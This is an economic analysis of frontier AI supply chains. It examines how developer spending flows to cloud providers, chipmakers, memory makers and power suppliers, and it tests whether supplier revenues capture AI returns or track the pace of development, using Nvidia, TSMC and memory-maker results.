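# Do chip, cloud and power suppliers capture the returns from frontier AI, and do their revenues show how fast it is developing?

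## Who pays whom in frontier AI, and what the question asks

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They need enormous amounts of computing capacity, or "compute", both for training, which means making a model, and for inference, which means running it for users. Most developers rent compute from cloud providers, which own data centres full of accelerators, chips built for this work such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The cloud providers buy the chips and the electricity. A supplier is any firm that sells compute, chips or electricity to developers, directly or through another firm.

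Because so much of the developers' money passes to suppliers, two ideas have become common. The first is that suppliers, rather than developers, end up with the returns from AI. Joshi (2026) gives a version of this in *AI is becoming a financial engineering business*, in which cloud providers take the first commercial returns and chipmakers sell the picks and shovels. The second is that suppliers' revenues show how fast frontier AI is developing more reliably than developers' own profits do. Both ideas are plausible, but they need different evidence, and Nvidia's rising sales alone don't prove either one.

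### Where a customer's dollar goes

*Global giants in the AI supply chain*, by Bank for International Settlements economists Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), divides the industry into five layers: computing hardware, infrastructure (data centres and cloud services), data, models, and applications. Customers' money enters at the application layer and moves down towards hardware.

Software companies pay Anthropic to use its Claude models. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about 58 cents on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, according to accounting figures reported by Sacra, a research firm. That includes compute for research and for training future models, so it is much more than the cost of answering customers.

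Most of the 58 cents goes to cloud providers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that a typical American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs its owner about $8.5 billion a year. Servers make up 60% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Electricity is only about 7%, or roughly $0.6 billion, assuming 14% extra power for cooling and other overheads, operation at 71% of capacity and a price of 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour. If the provider charged exactly its costs, 35 of the 58 cents would cover servers, 4 would go to the power supplier, and the other 19 would pay for the building, networking, maintenance and taxes.

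The most expensive parts of the servers are the accelerators. Nvidia's account for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, by Epoch AI's count, but Nvidia only designs them. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC manufactures nearly all leading-edge AI chips, working from other firms' designs. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the memory for that recent chip at $2,900, the packaging that joins the pieces at $1,100, and the processor itself at under 15% of the production cost. Nvidia sells the chip for about five times what it costs to make. If the whole 35 cents bought chips like this one, Nvidia would keep 28 cents to cover its research, other costs and profit. The memory maker would get about 3 cents and TSMC about 2.

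Nvidia's share is at most 28 cents, because servers contain other parts, some of the 35 cents is a return on the money the provider invested in them, and Anthropic also rents chips that Google and Amazon designed. Epoch AI adds that Nvidia sells most of these chips inside larger systems, probably at lower margins. The manufacturers' small shares look about right, though. Bernstein analysts, whose estimates appear in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, estimate that foundries and memory makers each account for 3–4% of the cost of building a data centre.

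These payments happen at different times. Developers use what customers pay them this month to rent chips that cloud providers bought a year or more ago. Nvidia's revenue this month comes from cloud providers adding capacity that developers will use later.

Frost and colleagues find that Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Amazon operate in most or all of the five layers, both selling their products and using them in-house. Google, for example, designs TPUs, rents them to Anthropic, owns Anthropic shares and trains its own frontier models. When Google DeepMind trains a model on Google's chips, no outside customer pays for the computing, so the training adds nothing to Google's cloud revenue, although Google still pays the firms that made the chips.

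### Money that does not come from customers

Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2025 was roughly double what it earned from customers, according to Zinner (2026) in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Investors, some of whom were also its suppliers, made up the difference.

In a hypothetical case, a cloud provider buys $10 million of new shares in a developer, and the developer spends the money renting the provider's computers. The provider then reports $10 million more revenue, even though none of the developer's customers has bought anything. The provider's cash is unchanged except for the cost of running the computers, and it now owns shares in the developer. Whether it has made any money depends on what those shares turn out to be worth.

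Such arrangements are common. Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, calculate that 55.2% of investment in AI firms between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI firms. Of that money, 46.4% passed between firms that also had a supply relationship. Some contracts explicitly tie investment to supply. For example, Zinner describes up to $15 billion of further Amazon financing that Anthropic can draw in $5 billion steps as it reaches computing capacity milestones.

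In *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* (2026), the economist Dean Baker criticizes these deals, arguing that much of what Anthropic pays Amazon and Alphabet for computing comes, directly or indirectly, from those two companies. His argument is stronger for 2025 than for 2026. By the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute bill was 55% of its revenue, so customers' payments were enough to cover it. Frost and colleagues also see ordinary motives for such deals, such as a developer's need to secure scarce inputs, but warn that the deals make the industry less transparent.

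Lenders are the other outside source of money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to a company set up to buy racks of TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the debt. Broadcom, a chip company that gains from every TPU deployment, promises to absorb part of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom also lends Anthropic the rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the interest on those loans compounds instead of falling due in cash. The sellers of the racks therefore get their money years before Anthropic finishes paying for the racks.

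So a supplier's revenue partly reflects what customers buy now and partly what investors expect them to buy later. Outsiders have trouble separating the two. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted eighteen supply, investment or hosting ties. The two sides named each other in only four of them.

### Five terms, one invented company

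The sums above mix several kinds of money, and the rest of the argument depends on separating them. Suppose a small company, Rackco, rents out accelerators. It pays $400 million for racks that will last four years, so it deducts $100 million a year from profit as depreciation. Each year it also spends $20 million on electricity and the site, and $30 million on research, sales and the office. Customers pay it $200 million a year. Rackco's owners could earn 10% on their money elsewhere at similar risk.

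| Term | Meaning | Rackco's first year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | What customers pay for the year's goods or services | $200m |
| Gross margin | The share of revenue left after the direct cost of those goods or services | $80m of $200m, or 40% |
| Operating profit | Revenue minus all running costs, including research and depreciation, before interest, tax and gains or losses on investments | $50m |
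| Capital expenditure | Spending on long-lived assets, which the accounts charge against profit over several years | $400m |
| Economic rent | Earnings above what it took to bring the input into use, including a normal return on capital | $50m − $40m = $10m |

Rackco reports a profit of $50 million in a year when its bank balance falls by $250 million, because it pays $400 million for racks up front but records the cost as $100 million a year for four years. The firm that sold the racks records the full $400 million as revenue at once. A supplier's revenue and its customer's profit therefore reflect the same purchase on different schedules.

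Economic rent is the least familiar of the five and matters most for who keeps the returns. A company can report a healthy-looking profit without earning any rent. If Rackco's revenue fell to $180 million, its operating profit would still be $30 million, but its owners would be $10 million worse off than if they had invested the money elsewhere, and they would not buy the racks again on those terms.

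Epoch AI puts the cost of a one-gigawatt site at $8.5 billion a year. That figure already includes a normal return, because it counts 24 cents a year for each dollar of server cost, enough to recover the purchase and pay for the capital. Any revenue above it is rent, so a provider that collected $10 billion a year from the site would earn $1.5 billion of rent. But Epoch AI also reports that the yearly cost would be about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted only three years, and $7 billion if it lasted seven. With $10 billion of revenue, the provider would fall $3 billion short in the first case and earn $3 billion of rent in the second. Nobody yet knows how long this generation of chips will keep producing revenue, so any estimate of cloud providers' rents is uncertain.

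Surplus is a wider quantity, equal to the most buyers would pay for AI services minus the real cost of providing them. Users keep part of it when they pay less than the service is worth to them, and developers and suppliers divide the rest. The price Rackco paid for its racks is not their real cost, because it includes whatever rent the chip designer earned on them.

### Tracking, capture and signalling

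The question in the title contains three claims.

Tracking is the claim that supplier revenue moves with development pace, meaning how fast developers train, improve and deploy frontier models. One reason to expect tracking is that more research compute should speed up progress. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55 times research compute raised to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling research compute while labour stays the same makes progress about 37% faster. However, a supplier's revenue does not separate research compute from the compute that serves customers.

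The capture claim is that suppliers keep most of the surplus. Joshi's picks-and-shovels argument is one version of it. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry analysis firm, gives a reason to doubt it: Nvidia and TSMC have barely raised prices in response to the recent jump in the value of AI models.

Signalling is the claim that supplier figures tell an observer how fast development is, or soon will be.

Each can be true without the others. For example, the pace of development, on some agreed measure, could double from one year to the next while the surplus grows from $100 million to $120 million.

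| Supplier | Revenue, year 1 | Revenue, year 2 | Share of surplus kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sells computing at cost | $50m | $100m | None |
| B charges a flat fee for a patent and has no costs | $80m | $80m | 80%, then 67% |

Supplier A's revenue tracks the pace of AI development perfectly, but A captures none of the surplus, most of which goes to Supplier B, whose revenue does not track the pace at all. Whether A's revenue is a useful signal depends on facts outside the table. If A is a private company that publishes no accounts, or publishes them eighteen months late, an observer learns nothing useful from its revenue. Revenue that does not track the current pace can also be a useful signal. If developers order chips a year before they use them, a chipmaker's sales may bear little relation to this quarter's pace and still be a good forecast of next year's.

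### Who wants to know

Investors care mostly about whether suppliers capture the returns from frontier AI, since a supplier whose sales double without any profit is a poor investment. Forecasters want to know whether suppliers' revenues show how fast frontier AI is developing. They would use even an unprofitable company's accounts if those were published on time.

Whether suppliers' revenues show how fast frontier AI is developing also matters to people who want it to slow down, or at least want to know whether it has. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* was published in September 2026, as the company's chief executive was calling for developers to pace themselves. It acknowledges that the public cannot see what goes on inside these companies, and proposes that they report, among other things, how they allocate their compute. Developers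 would be reporting those figures about themselves, whereas suppliers' accounts come from other companies, and listed suppliers have to publish theirs every quarter. Those accounts might not show a slowdown, though, because a developer that stopped training could use the same chips to serve customers.

Purchase commitments also affect who would resist a slowdown. These are contracts to buy capacity or goods in future, often payable whether or not the buyer uses them. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases come to about $895.4 billion, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Its customers can mostly cut their use at little or no notice, a mismatch Kahn (2026) describes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A developer in this position would still owe the money if it slowed down and lost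 sales, and suppliers that own its shares would have their own reasons to object. Some of the contracts are easier to end than others. Zinner notes that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum sums "regardless of actual usage", whereas either side can end the large SpaceXAI agreements on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

### The order of the test

The report starts with how to measure the pace of AI progress, because without an agreed measure nobody can check whether revenue follows it. It then covers the earnings of chip and memory suppliers, cloud providers, power suppliers and developers, in the terms set out above. These earnings bear directly on capture, which concerns how large the rents are and who holds them. Tracking is harder to test because supplier revenue and almost every measure of AI progress have climbed steeply, and two rising series will correlate strongly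 even if they are unrelated (a spurious correlation). The useful evidence is whether they speed up and slow down together. Share and bond prices allow a separate check, since they react to news within minutes. Signalling comes last because it depends on all of these results, and on whether suppliers' prices and shortages themselves change how fast developers can progress.

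## Choosing a measure of how fast frontier development moves

No single number measures the pace of frontier AI development. Some measures track inputs, meaning the chips, computing and money developers use, and others track outputs, such as better models or more use of them. Epoch AI publishes data on every measure below except tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

| Measure | What it counts | How often new figures appear | Latest value |
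|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | Calculations used to train one model | When someone can estimate a new model | About 5-fold growth a year since 2020 |
| Chip sales | Computing power of the AI chips sold in a quarter | Quarterly | About 2.5-fold growth a year since 2024 |
| Installed capacity | Computing power of all AI chips sold so far | Quarterly | Up 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 |
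| Research spending | What a developer spends on making models | Irregularly | No regular figure; Anthropic's whole compute bill is growing 4-fold a year |
| Capability index | Combined scores on many tests | With each major release | 174, after rising about 14 points a year |
| Frontier releases | Models that set a record on the index | With each record | Seven in 2025, at least six in 2026 by 9 November |
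| Tokens served | Text processed for users | No regular series | Demand growing much faster than supply |

### Training runs

The compute used to train a single model is the input closest to the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% range of four- to sixfold. Our World in Data, a site that charts Epoch AI's database, gives 4.3-fold a year since 2010 for a wider group of notable models. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

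That record is surprisingly low. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶. GPT-6 Astra's figure, fourteen months later, is 1.9 times as large, whereas fivefold annual growth would have made it about 6.5 times as large. Either growth has slowed or larger runs are missing from the data. The second is quite possible, because about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. The top seven models on the list come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, and none come from Anthropic, which set the latest capability record.

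### Chips sold and chips installed

Chips differ in computing power, so Epoch AI converts them into "H100-equivalents", after the Nvidia chip that dominated in 2023 and 2024. It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, a low-precision arithmetic common in AI, by the H100's rate. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped about 65% more of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second, but Epoch AI estimates that their combined computing power doubled.

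In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for H100s. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its latest quarter in July.

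Installed capacity is the total computing power of all AI chips sold to date. At the start of 2026 it was more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. It responds slowly to changes in sales. If it grew 2.6-fold in one year and sales were the same the next year, it would still grow by another 62%. Chip sales therefore show a slowdown earlier, but installed capacity is closer to the computing power developers can use.

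Peak arithmetic also leaves out some of the ways newer chips are better. An AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, needs fast memory and fast links between chips. Li took these into account in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) and found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The larger figure measures growth in how much AI the world can run, but it is weak evidence of how quickly developers are making better models.

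None of these totals measures frontier developers' compute alone, either. According to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. It estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or roughly 7% to 17% of the world's total. A developer can increase its compute faster than the world total grows for years by taking a larger share of it. If a developer with 10% of the world's capacity quadrupled its own each year while the total grew 2.6-fold, it would hold 15% after one year and 36% after three. By the end of the sixth year, it would need more chips than exist.

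### What developers spend compute on

Spending figures do isolate individual developers. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI finds that this bill is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI's.

It is hard to find out what the money was for. A developer uses compute for experiments, for the final training runs of the models it releases, and for inference. Epoch AI could separate research compute from other compute only for Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. At Z.ai, research compute made up 58% of all spending in the first half of 2025.

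Final training runs can be a modest part of a developer's total compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, most of it on research and experiments, and that only a minority of the research compute went into the final runs of released models. The split may have changed since, but if it is still similar, the size of the largest training run leaves out most of the computing that produces a new model.

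### Capability scores

The broadest output measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

Epoch AI finds the trend by drawing a straight line through the models that set a record when they came out. Its line for the ten record-setters from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 rises 6 points a year. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have a separate line. It covers thirteen models, starts in September 2024 and rises 14 points a year.

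Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set a new record of 174. The trend line was at about 168 that week, so the model arrived around five months early. On its own, this is weak evidence of a faster trend, because Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record reached almost exactly 174. But the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, was also above the line, by about three points, and two such records in a row are stronger evidence than one.

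This index is poorly suited to quarterly comparisons. It rises 14 points a year, or 3.5 a quarter, but the 90% range for a single model is often about 3 points either side of its score. That uncertainty could easily hide a one-quarter slowdown, even though suppliers' quarterly accounts would be precise enough to show a matching dip.

Because index gains are additive and compute growth is multiplicative, the fair comparison is between points gained and the growth rate of the input. Since 2024 the index has risen steadily by about 14 points a year, while chip sales have grown 2.5-fold a year. A chart of the two would show a straight line next to a steep curve, but that wouldn't mean that progress is falling behind.

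The industry's record can also hide differences between developers. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist breaks the index down by company. On this reading, the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If this is right, a test of supplier revenue should match suppliers to their own customers where possible, since there was no reason to expect a jump in revenue in 2024 at a firm that sells mostly to Anthropic.

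In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures. One was the "time horizon" used by METR, an evaluation group, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The capabilities index and some of the other measures had sped up when reasoning models arrived. But an index depends on its tests, and tests lose their value once models pass nearly all of them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

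### Releases and tokens

Anyone can easily count releases on the day they happen. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that no model since has led for as long. By 2025, a model set a new record every seven or eight weeks on average.

The count gives every record equal weight. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, while Claude Fable 5.2 beat its predecessor by 5. The record rose by about 12 points in 2025 and by 19 from the end of that year to 9 November 2026, but the number of records barely shows this acceleration. Developers also choose when to release a new model and what to call it, so marketing can affect the count.

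Tokens served would be the most direct measure of deployment, but developers disclose their totals when they choose and in different formats, so the best evidence is indirect. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates the world's inference capacity and finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. When capacity is that short, the number of tokens served depends on how many chips are available and how efficiently developers use them, which makes it partly a measure of inputs.

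### The circularity trap

If the pace of frontier development is measured by how much compute developers buy, supplier revenue follows it almost by definition, because a developer's payment for compute is its cloud provider's revenue.

Chip sales, measured in units of computing power, are less independent of revenue than they look, because Nvidia does not publish how many chips it sells and Epoch AI estimates the number from Nvidia's reported compute revenue. Epoch assumes that 95% to 99% of that revenue comes from hardware, then uses the mix of chips and their prices to estimate how many were sold.

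Suppose Nvidia sells only H100s, at the $25,000 that Epoch AI uses as their price, and reports $25 billion of revenue. Dividing revenue by price gives an estimate of one million chips. If revenue doubles, the estimate doubles to two million, and a chart of estimated chips against revenue shows a perfect fit. The fit would be just as good if none of the chips were in use. It would also be just as good if the estimate were wrong. If Nvidia had doubled its price without announcing it and sold the same million chips, the estimate would still be two million.

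In practice, revenue tracks computing power less closely, because a dollar buys different amounts of computing from different suppliers. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e in the last quarter of 2025 bought nearly six times as much computing power as a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100s, and a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 bought 2.3 times as much. A shift from Nvidia's chips to Google's would therefore raise the computing power sold by much more than revenue. These figures describe prices and don't show that revenue tracks the development of better models.

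The size of a training run avoids part of the problem, since it describes one model rather than anyone's sales. Capability scores avoid nearly all of it, because chip sales raise a model's score only if the developer does something useful with the chips.

### More capability from the same compute

The circularity would matter less if capability depended only on compute, but developers also find better algorithms (designs and training methods) that produce the same result with less compute.

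Suppose the largest training run grows fivefold a year, while the compute needed for a given result falls to a third. The second figure is close to what Epoch AI estimated from language models released up to 2023. This year's run would then be equivalent to using 15 times (5 × 3) as much compute as last year's. A developer that froze the size of its training runs would still gain threefold. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts as an equal step, that is about 40% of the usual yearly progress. Freezing all research compute would probably slow progress more, because developers find better algorithms partly by running experiments. Tadepalli's model of software progress includes research compute for this reason.

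Google's small Gemma models are a recent example. In Epoch AI's data, Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns), scored 122 in June 2024. Gemma 4, with 31 billion, scored 142 in April 2026, matching o1, which had set the record for all models less than sixteen months earlier. Gemma 4 is only slightly larger than Gemma 2, though Google may have spent more on training it and it may write more tokens per answer.

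More recent estimates cover the cost of using models rather than training them. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that no other transformative technology has become cheaper so quickly.

Better chips explain some of this. The GB300's 2.3-fold advantage over the H100 took about three years to achieve, or roughly 1.3-fold a year. Li's figures suggest another 1.8-fold gain in the latest year from faster memory and links between chips, for a combined gain of about 2.4-fold. Even if costs fell only ninefold a year, better algorithms, smaller models and thinner profit margins would have to account for a nearly fourfold fall. This rough calculation cannot separate those three, but it suggests that efficiency gains are at least as important as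 better hardware.

Supplier revenue could in principle fall while AI progress sped up, if developers needed fewer chips for each improvement. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes how total spending has so far kept rising, because usage has grown faster than computing has become cheaper. Usage may not always grow fast enough to offset the lower prices.

### At least two measures, with training kept apart

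A fair test of whether supplier revenue tracks frontier development needs at least one input measure and one output measure. Chip sales are the most practical input measure because new figures appear every quarter, and training compute is a useful check where estimates exist. The capabilities index is the best available output measure, provided the comparison covers a year or more. If revenue rises with chip sales but has no relation to the index, revenue growth shows that suppliers are selling more but can't be used to judge how fast models are improving.

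The test also has to separate training from deployment. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first major stage of making a model, for its next frontier model by six weeks, to January. If Anthropic uses the chips to serve customers in the meantime, its suppliers' revenue might not change, and it could even serve more tokens, although its next model would arrive later.

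## Measuring what chip and memory makers earn

Nvidia sells more AI computing power than any other company and publishes its data-centre revenue every quarter. Its total revenue grew 126% in the year to January 2024, during the rush for H100s, and 114% the following year, according to TickerGate's *NVIDIA (NVDA) Revenue & Revenue Breakdown*. The table below shows only data-centre revenue, from a series Nvidia published with its July 2026 results, plus the results for October. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and internet companies.

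| Quarter ending | Data-centre revenue | Change on previous quarter | Change on a year earlier | Hyperscalers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $22.6bn | – | – | 48% |
| July 2024 | $26.3bn | +16% | – | 51% |
| October 2024 | $30.8bn | +17% | – | 51% |
| January 2025 | $35.6bn | +16% | – | 56% |
| April 2025 | $39.1bn | +10% | +73% | 57% |
| July 2025 | $41.1bn | +5% | +56% | 59% |
| October 2025 | $51.2bn | +25% | +66% | 69% |
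| January 2026 | $62.3bn | +22% | +75% | 68% |
| April 2026 | $75.2bn | +21% | +92% | 57% |
| July 2026 | $89.0bn | +18% | +117% | 55% |
| October 2026 | $107.6bn | +21% | +110% | 56% |

Growth slowed in the first half of 2025 and then recovered strongly. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had total revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%. Its operating profit was $77.5 billion, 115% more than a year earlier.

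If a measure of how fast AI is developing tracks Nvidia's revenue, it should show the same dip and recovery, either at about the same time or after a steady lag.

Hyperscalers led the recovery, buying 45% more in the quarter to October 2025 than in the previous quarter, while sales to Nvidia's other data-centre customers fell 5%. In 2026 the other customers led growth. Their purchases in the October 2026 quarter were 195% higher than a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). This group, which Nvidia calls "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise", includes specialised cloud companies that rent chips to AI developers, so some of its growth may still come from frontier developers.

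However, which group led depends on how Nvidia sorts its customers. Nvidia introduced the two groups in early 2026 and moved billions of dollars of past sales between them three months later. Its earlier table showed sales to the other customers rising 21% in the October 2025 quarter, while the revised table showed them falling 5%. The data-centre totals are the same in both versions, so they are safer to use than the split.

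### Price and quantity

Revenue can rise because a company sells more or because it charges more. For AI chips:

growth in revenue = growth in computing power sold × growth in revenue per unit of computing power

Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 2.17-fold in the year to July 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing 2.17 by 2.5 gives 0.87, so on these figures revenue per unit of computing power fell by about 13%, and Nvidia's revenue grew because it sold much more computing power.

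Over the same year, Nvidia's gross margin rose from 72.4% to 75.0%, but its gross profit per unit of computing power fell. If a unit sold for $100 in July 2025, it cost Nvidia $27.60 to supply and left a gross profit of $72.40. A year later, the same unit sold for about $87, cost about $22 and left about $65.

The 13% figure is rough, mainly because the computing-power estimate includes every maker's chips, while the revenue is Nvidia's alone. If Nvidia's share of the computing power sold had slipped from 70% to 61% during the year, its own sales of computing power would have grown about 2.17-fold, the same as its revenue, and its price per unit of computing power would not have changed.

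Including networking equipment creates an error in the other direction. Nvidia counts it as data-centre revenue, and Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* reports that networking revenue grew 162% in the October 2025 quarter, while computing revenue grew 56%. If networking also grew faster in the year to July 2026, revenue from the chips themselves rose less than 2.17-fold and their price fell by more than 13%.

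The 2.5-fold figure is also an average since 2024, so growth in a single year can differ from it. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose only 1.56-fold in the year to July 2025, so applying the average to that year implies that the price fell by 37%. Some of that apparent fall probably reflects slower than average growth in the computing power Nvidia sold.

The calculation is also partly circular, because Epoch AI infers Nvidia's chip sales from its revenue. A shipment count would solve the problem, but Nvidia gave neither a count nor an average price for its new Vera Rubin systems (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*).

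*AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, SemiAnalysis, 2026) estimates the capital cost of Nvidia's GB300 systems at $37.40 per watt and that of Vera Rubin systems at $38.10. Vera Rubin delivers more than twice the performance per watt, so a unit of performance costs about half as much. Nvidia only began shipping Vera Rubin in the October 2026 quarter, so most of this decline had not yet affected its revenue.

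The size of the fall also depends on the unit. Based on Epoch AI's figures for performance per dollar, 8-bit computing is about 57% cheaper on the GB300 than on the H100. But Nishball and colleagues find that the best GB300 setup produces about 17 times as many tokens per second as the best H100 setup, while each chip costs only about 70% more to own and run, which makes each token about 90% cheaper. Nvidia's revenue therefore understates growth in the number of tokens its chips can produce by even more than it understates growth in their raw computing power.

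### Where margins rose most

Memory makers' margins rose far more than Nvidia's or TSMC's in 2026. The next table compares each company's third-quarter results, or the nearest equivalent, with those of a year earlier. The last column shows the increase in operating profit divided by the increase in revenue.

| Company | Latest quarterly revenue | Growth in a year | Operating margin, 2025 to 2026 | Share of extra revenue that became operating profit |
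|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8bn | 2.0-fold | 63% to 67% | 71% |
| TSMC | $46.7bn | 1.4-fold | 51% to 59% | 75% |
| SK Hynix | 104.6tn won | 4.3-fold | 47% to 80% | 90% |
| Micron | $54.2bn | 4.8-fold | 32% to 81% | 93% |
| Samsung, all divisions | 195.3tn won | 2.3-fold | 14% to 55% | 87% |

Samsung's overall results understate the change because they include phones and televisions. Its chip division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won on revenue of 147.1 trillion won, a margin of 72%, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026).

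The memory makers' revenue grew mostly because prices rose. Nishball and colleagues reported in May 2026 that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year, and they kept climbing. A standard PC memory chip that sold for $13 in March cost $26 by September, according to the Korean journalist 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 엔비디아도 넘은 '영업익 100조'...2028년에도 좋다[종합]*.

Micron's accounts allow a rough version of the price and quantity calculation. 박 (2026), in *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*, gives its revenue and operating profit for June to August 2026 and for the same months of 2025. Revenue minus operating profit gives Micron's running costs, which rose 37%, from $7.7 billion to $10.5 billion. If each unit of memory cost the same to make and sell in both years, Micron sold 37% more memory at 3.5 times the price. Quantity may have grown faster than that, because a factory's costs don't rise in proportion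 to its output. But Micron would have had to sell about 2.2 times as much memory for quantity to contribute as much as price to the rise in revenue.

AI developers did not pay all of those higher prices. Micron's units serving phones, PCs, cars and other devices brought in 37% of its revenue. Micron had an 88% margin even on consumer memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. Its PC and phone business was the only one that shipped less memory than in the previous quarter. AI data centres have made memory scarce for everyone, so some of the growth in memory makers' revenue comes from people buying laptops.

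Micron has been earning better margins on ordinary memory than on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the kind that sits beside the processor in an accelerator. Its total profit is therefore a poor guide to how many accelerators the industry is building. Micron expects the gap in margins to narrow as HBM prices rise.

TSMC's gains were smaller. Its gross margin rose from 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025 (The Motley Fool, *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025) to 66.4% a year later. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, made up 68% of its revenue (张, *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*). Most of the rest came from smartphones.

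Adding these companies' revenues together would count some money more than once, since Nvidia's revenue includes what it pays TSMC and the memory makers. Operating profits don't have this problem. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together made about $187 billion of operating profit in their latest quarters, up from roughly $21 billion a year earlier, with won converted at the 2026 exchange rate for both figures. Nvidia's operating profit rose from $36 billion to $77.5 billion, and by autumn 2026 Samsung alone was earning more than Nvidia.

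Net profit would have been misleading, because it also reflects taxes and gains or losses on investments. SK Hynix's net profit fell 58% from the previous quarter while its operating profit set a record, according to Telecompaper's *SK Hynix posts record operating profit on AI demand*.

### Return on capital

A high margin is less impressive if a company had to build expensive factories to earn it. Return on equity accounts for this by dividing a year's net profit by the money shareholders have in the business.

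Nvidia earned $31.9 billion of net profit in the quarter to October 2025, equivalent to $127.6 billion a year, on $118.9 billion of equity, an annualized return on equity of about 107% (Nvidia, 2025). TSMC's return on equity was 37.8% in the third quarter of 2025 and 45.5% a year later, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*. The two companies' returns differ much more than their margins because TSMC owns the factories. TSMC spent $13.8 billion on plant and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, or 30% of its revenue, compared with 3% for Nvidia in the October 2025 quarter.

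Nvidia's figure somewhat overstates its return, because accountants treat research as a running cost and leave it out of capital. Adding three years of research at the October 2025 rate, about $56 billion, to capital would lower the return to around 73%. That is still several times the 10% that Rackco's owners could have earned elsewhere, and so is TSMC's return, so both companies are probably earning large economic rents. The memory makers also own expensive factories, so their 80% margins don't mean they earn a higher return than Nvidia.

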